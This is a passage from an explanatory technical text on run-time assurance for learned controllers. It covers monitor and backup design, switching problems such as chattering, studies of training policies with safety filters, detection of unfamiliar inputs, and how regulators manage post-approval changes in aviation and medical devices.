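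The US Air Force's F-16s provide a precedent. They have an automatic system that takes control when a collision with the ground is imminent, performs a recovery manoeuvre, and hands control back to the pilot. ASTM uses this system as an example, with the pilot as the "unassured function". A pilot's decisions, like a learned controller's, cannot be traced back to written requirements.

However, the monitor's prediction comes from a model of the plant and its surroundings. In the braking example, it relies on the following assumptions:

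- The brakes deliver at least 2 metres per second squared. If a wet surface halves this, a vehicle at 10 metres per second needs 55 metres instead of 30. A monitor that switches at 30 metres would let it hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.
- The sensors are accurate. If the speed reading may be 0.5 metres per second too low and the distance reading 1 metre too long, the monitor has to switch at 33.8 metres.
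- The obstacle stands still. If it approaches at 3 metres per second, it covers 16.5 metres in the 5.5 seconds the vehicle takes to stop.

An environment definition is therefore still necessary, but it can be much smaller.

| Part of the definition | What the policy's training needs | What the monitor and backup need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics | The response to every action | The weakest response of the backup's own manoeuvre, and a prediction one step ahead for the policy's actions |
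| Disturbances | Types, strengths and frequencies | The worst combination to withstand |
| Delays and sensor errors | Realistic values and their variation | Upper limits |
| Other agents | Typical behaviour and reactions | The most dangerous behaviour to withstand |
| Reward | A balance between speed, comfort and safety | None, only a boundary that the system must not cross |

Limits are easier to justify than distributions, because an engineer can measure the brakes on the worst permitted surface without knowing how often the vehicle will drive on it. But wide limits make the monitor intervene early. If it is always set for a wet surface, it will take control 55 metres from the obstacle even when the surface is dry.

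ASTM also requires designers to calculate the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions that at least one monitor and at least one backup can handle. If the monitors cover 99% of conditions and the backups cover 98%, the system may cover as little as 97%. Designers must ensure that the system operates only within this coverage, so someone still has to watch for conditions outside it.

The backup also needs a safe state it can reach. A delivery vehicle can stop. An aircraft can't do that in mid-air, so the backup for a landing policy could go around instead, but only with enough engine power and fuel. An insulin controller can stop the pump, but insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, so the monitor has to intervene long before glucose is low.

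When several vehicles act at once, whether one vehicle's state is safe can depend on what the others do. In Dunlap and colleagues' simulations of spacecraft inspection, a central monitor for all the spacecraft never failed, but separate monitors for each spacecraft could not assure safety in some situations.

Run-time assurance therefore takes much of the certification burden off the learned policy, but the policy's quality still affects how often the backup must take over. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

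### When switching causes problems

A false alarm can be dangerous, because braking hard unnecessarily on a busy road may cause a rear-end collision. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 checks would interrupt the policy an average of 3.6 times an hour. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate in the system's specification.

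A monitor may also switch rapidly back and forth between the policy and the backup, which engineers call chattering. For example, the backup brakes, the danger passes, the policy accelerates, and the monitor intervenes again. This wears out the brakes and may be uncomfortable. It can even make a system unstable when each controller is stable on its own.

For example, suppose a vehicle has a position error x and a speed error y, and two controllers change them as follows in each step:

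- Controller A turns x into a speed error twice as large and removes the old speed error.
- Controller B turns y into a position error twice as large and removes the old position error.

With a starting error of x = 1, controller A produces an error of y = 2 after one step and no error after two. Controller B also removes any error within two steps. But if the system alternates between them, the error grows from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8.

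The remedy is a minimum dwell time, which is how long a controller must stay in charge before the next switch. Two steps would be enough here. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time to ensure the system has settled under the backup before the policy regains control. Simplex is the usual name for an arrangement that switches between a high-performance controller and a trusted one. The dwell time applies only to returning control to the policy, since delaying a switch to the backup could cause the accident the monitor is meant to prevent.

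A long dwell time also keeps the slower, more cautious backup in control of the vehicle more of the time. DEPLOY-RL's fallback, a conventional controller, has the same drawback when the method does not approve a policy.

### Training with the monitor switched on

If a monitor will be active in service, developers could also use it in training to prevent crashes, but the policy might then never learn to avoid danger by itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) investigated this risk by training 880 policies in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes or changes one part of a method at a time to find out what each contributes.

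The policies had three simulated tasks. One was to keep a pendulum upright, and the other two were to dock a spacecraft in two and in three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The researchers compared:

- two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO learns from the actions of its current policy, and SAC can also reuse older data.
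- five training arrangements: no monitor, no monitor but a penalty for unsafe states, a monitor, a monitor with a penalty for each intervention, and a monitor whose corrected actions the policy learned from as if they were its own.
- four kinds of monitor. Some used a boundary calculated in advance, while others simulated the backup. Some handed over completely, while others changed the policy's action as little as possible.

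They trained ten policies for each combination, each with different random numbers, and tested each finished policy 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off. The table gives success rates for PPO with a monitor that simulates the backup and hands over completely.

| Task and training | Monitor on | Monitor off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, with or without a penalty | 100% | 100% |
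| 2D docking, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, penalty for interventions | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies "sometimes" come to depend on the monitor, and that chance partly determines which ones do. A penalty for interventions makes dependence less likely. Each row covers only ten policies, so a few unlucky ones can change a success rate considerably.

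A policy may also depend on the monitor even if it succeeds about as often without it. In 2D docking with a boundary calculated in advance and no penalty, PPO policies succeeded in 85% of tests with the monitor and 83% without it. But without the monitor, they broke a safety limit in 155 of about 230 steps on average. When the monitor was on, it intervened in 242 of about 349 steps, so the backup was in control most of the time.

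The monitor did not guarantee a safe docking either, even with its speed limit perfectly enforced. As printed, the limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre of distance. At 20 metres this allows about 0.24 metres per second, but the task counts anything above 0.2 as a crash.

Training without a monitor and penalising unsafe states was the best overall choice in the study. Where training must also be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a monitor and penalising the controller when the monitor intervenes. They found that monitors helped PPO more than SAC, but SAC almost never docked in the published 2D results with a precalculated boundary. They suspect this is partly because the reward was designed for PPO.

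### What later studies found

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied the size of the penalty. Their policies flew a small drone along a figure of eight while a safety filter kept it within limits. A safety filter is a monitor that corrects an action as little as possible. The highest possible score in simulation was 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
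| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

When the penalty was small, the policies became almost useless without the filter. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence and kept the score within 2% of the best. It also cut chattering, measured by how quickly the commands changed, to about a quarter of the level in the first row. Even so, all the policies broke some limits when the filter was off, so an equal score does not show that they were as safe without it.

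In the first row, a policy that had never trained with the filter lost about 10% of its score when the filter was added. This also matters for certification, because adding a monitor to a finished policy changes its environment, and tests without the monitor do not show how the two will behave together.

The real flights show that a monitor's guarantee can be fragile. The filter needs an upper limit on its model's error. The researchers measured errors as large as 0.1267 but set the limit at 0.0515 because they considered many of the large errors outliers. The formal guarantee therefore did not cover the largest errors they had measured.

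A controller that depends on its monitor need not perform worse if the monitor is always on. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that training with a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance if the same filter stays on in service. A perfect filter blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable failure and no others. The proof also assumes that the plant's dynamics never change. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter" so that they avoid needless corrections.

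Perfect filters are hard to build. Oh and colleagues say that the exact calculation does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, so they used neural networks to approximate it. In their simulated driving tasks, a filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety let some violations through. A second filter, which simulated the backup before each action, let none through because the vehicle could always stop safely.

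A policy's dependence on its monitor still affects the safety calculation. Suppose the monitor fails on one flight in a million. If the policy needs correcting on only one flight in 1,000 and the two events are independent, both happen on one flight in a billion. A dependent policy needs correcting on every flight, so nearly every monitor failure could cause an accident, and the risk is a thousand times higher, at about one flight in a million. An applicant who claims that the policy and monitor protect each other should therefore test the policy with the monitor off.

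In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) extend this kind of training to simultaneous limits on position, speed, attitude, temperature and power. They also run the policy and the monitor at different rates to balance training performance against safety.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A braking monitor checks only whether the vehicle can stop. Another kind of monitor compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar.

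Checking each variable separately is not enough. Suppose a faster approach normally goes with a higher descent rate, with a correlation of 0.9. An approach that is 1.5 standard deviations faster than average and descends 1.5 standard deviations more slowly is unremarkable on each measure, but the combination is very unusual. If x and y are the two deviations and ρ is the correlation, engineers can calculate a squared distance from the training data:

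D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

This gives 45 for the unusual approach and 2.4 for one that is both faster and steeper by the same amounts. If the data follow a bell curve, about one normal reading in 1,000 exceeds 13.8, so 13.8 could serve as the alarm threshold.

An unfamiliar state is not the same as one outside the declared operating domain. Suppose the landing policy is permitted to operate in gusts of up to 25 knots.

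| | Familiar from training | Unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the domain | A 10-knot gust on a dry runway: continue | A 12-knot gust on a damp runway, if training hardly ever combined the two: warn the crew or use the backup |
| Outside the domain | A 27-knot gust, if training went up to 30: hand over, because the approval does not cover it | A 40-knot gust: hand over |

Comparing conditions with the declared limits is enough to detect every case in the bottom row, provided that the aircraft can measure the gusts. A detector for the top right case needs a record of how often each combination occurred in training.

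Detectors have to balance missed detections against false alarms. In a 2018 study of image recognition, Liang, Li and Srikant set their detector, ODIN, to accept 95% of familiar pictures. In one test it missed 4.3% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for a simpler method. These rates are for photographs and do not carry over to flight data, but a controller would need a false-alarm rate far below 5%. At ten checks a second, 5% would mean an alarm every two seconds. Limiting false alarms to one in 100 hours would require a rate of about 3 in 10 million, and a threshold that strict would miss more unfamiliar inputs.

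Whether an input is familiar does not reliably indicate whether it is safe. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, therefore proposes SMARLA, a monitor that instead predicts safety violations from the policy's own estimates of how much reward each action will bring. This may give an earlier warning than waiting for a limit to be crossed, but the estimates come from the training environment. If the simulator's gusts were too mild, the estimates may be too optimistic in stronger gusts, when a warning is most needed.

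### When the world changes after approval

Some changes cannot be detected from any single input. If the probability of a hard landing rises from 2% to 3%, each approach may still look familiar, and an airline can detect the change only by counting outcomes.

If the airline sets an alarm at 30 hard landings in 1,000 continued approaches, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% when the rate is still 2%, but the airline would miss a rise to 3% almost half the time. With an alarm at 100 in 4,000, the chance of either mistake is roughly 2 to 3%, but if the rate has risen to 3%, about 40 extra hard landings will have occurred by the end of those 4,000 approaches.

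Wear affects both the policy and the monitor that is supposed to catch its mistakes. If the brakes in the earlier example weaken from 2 to 1.6 metres per second squared, the vehicle's stopping distance from 10 metres per second rises from 30 to 36.3 metres, but the policy and monitor are still based on the stronger brakes. ASTM allows limits that change during operation, so the monitor could estimate the braking strength from recent stops, with a margin for errors in that estimate.

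New traffic can invalidate an environment definition without any change to the aircraft. If delivery drones start using the airspace near an airport, a policy trained without them may respond badly, and a monitor designed for slower intruders may react too late.

A software update elsewhere in the aircraft can also affect the controller and its monitor. If a new sensor driver delays each reading by 0.1 seconds, an aircraft moving at 10 metres per second travels another metre before the monitor reacts. The policy may also perform worse if it learned to control the plant without that delay.

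### Three ways to manage changes

In a change-impact analysis for conventional software under DO-178C, engineers use traceability, data flow, control flow and timing to find which parts a change affects, then verify those parts again. This would work well for the sensor driver, because timing analysis would reveal the longer delay, but it works badly for a retrained network, which has no smaller parts to check separately.

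Under the FDA's predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. For an insulin policy, the plan might allow retraining with data from more patients if the new version causes no more low glucose than the old one in a fixed set of tests. The plan would also need to specify the simulator and the reward.

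In its 2024 concept paper, EASA proposes continuous safety assessment of systems in service. Applicants would decide in advance which data to record, such as the number of hard landings, then use them to check whether the system still performs safely and the design assumptions still hold.

| | Conventional change-impact analysis | FDA change control plan | EASA continuous assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
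| What starts it | A proposed change to the product | A planned update | Data from operation |
| Main question | What else does this change affect? | Does the update stay within the agreed plan? | Are the original assumptions still true? |
| Weakness for learned policies | Retraining can affect everything | Nobody can list every useful update in advance | Rare dangers take a long time to show up |

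Run-time assurance offers a fourth option for retraining. ASTM intends its standard to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, because the monitor and backup stay the same. The Delft rule is far stricter, requiring a new certification for any change at Level A. Developers should still check how often the new policy triggers the monitor. If they change the monitor instead, they should retest the policy with the new monitor, and perhaps retrain the policy if it learned to rely on the old one.

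An airline that found its hard-landing rate had risen to 3% would need several of these methods. The recorded approaches would reveal the problem. The manufacturer could use most of the recordings to correct the simulator and the rest to check it, then retrain the policy.
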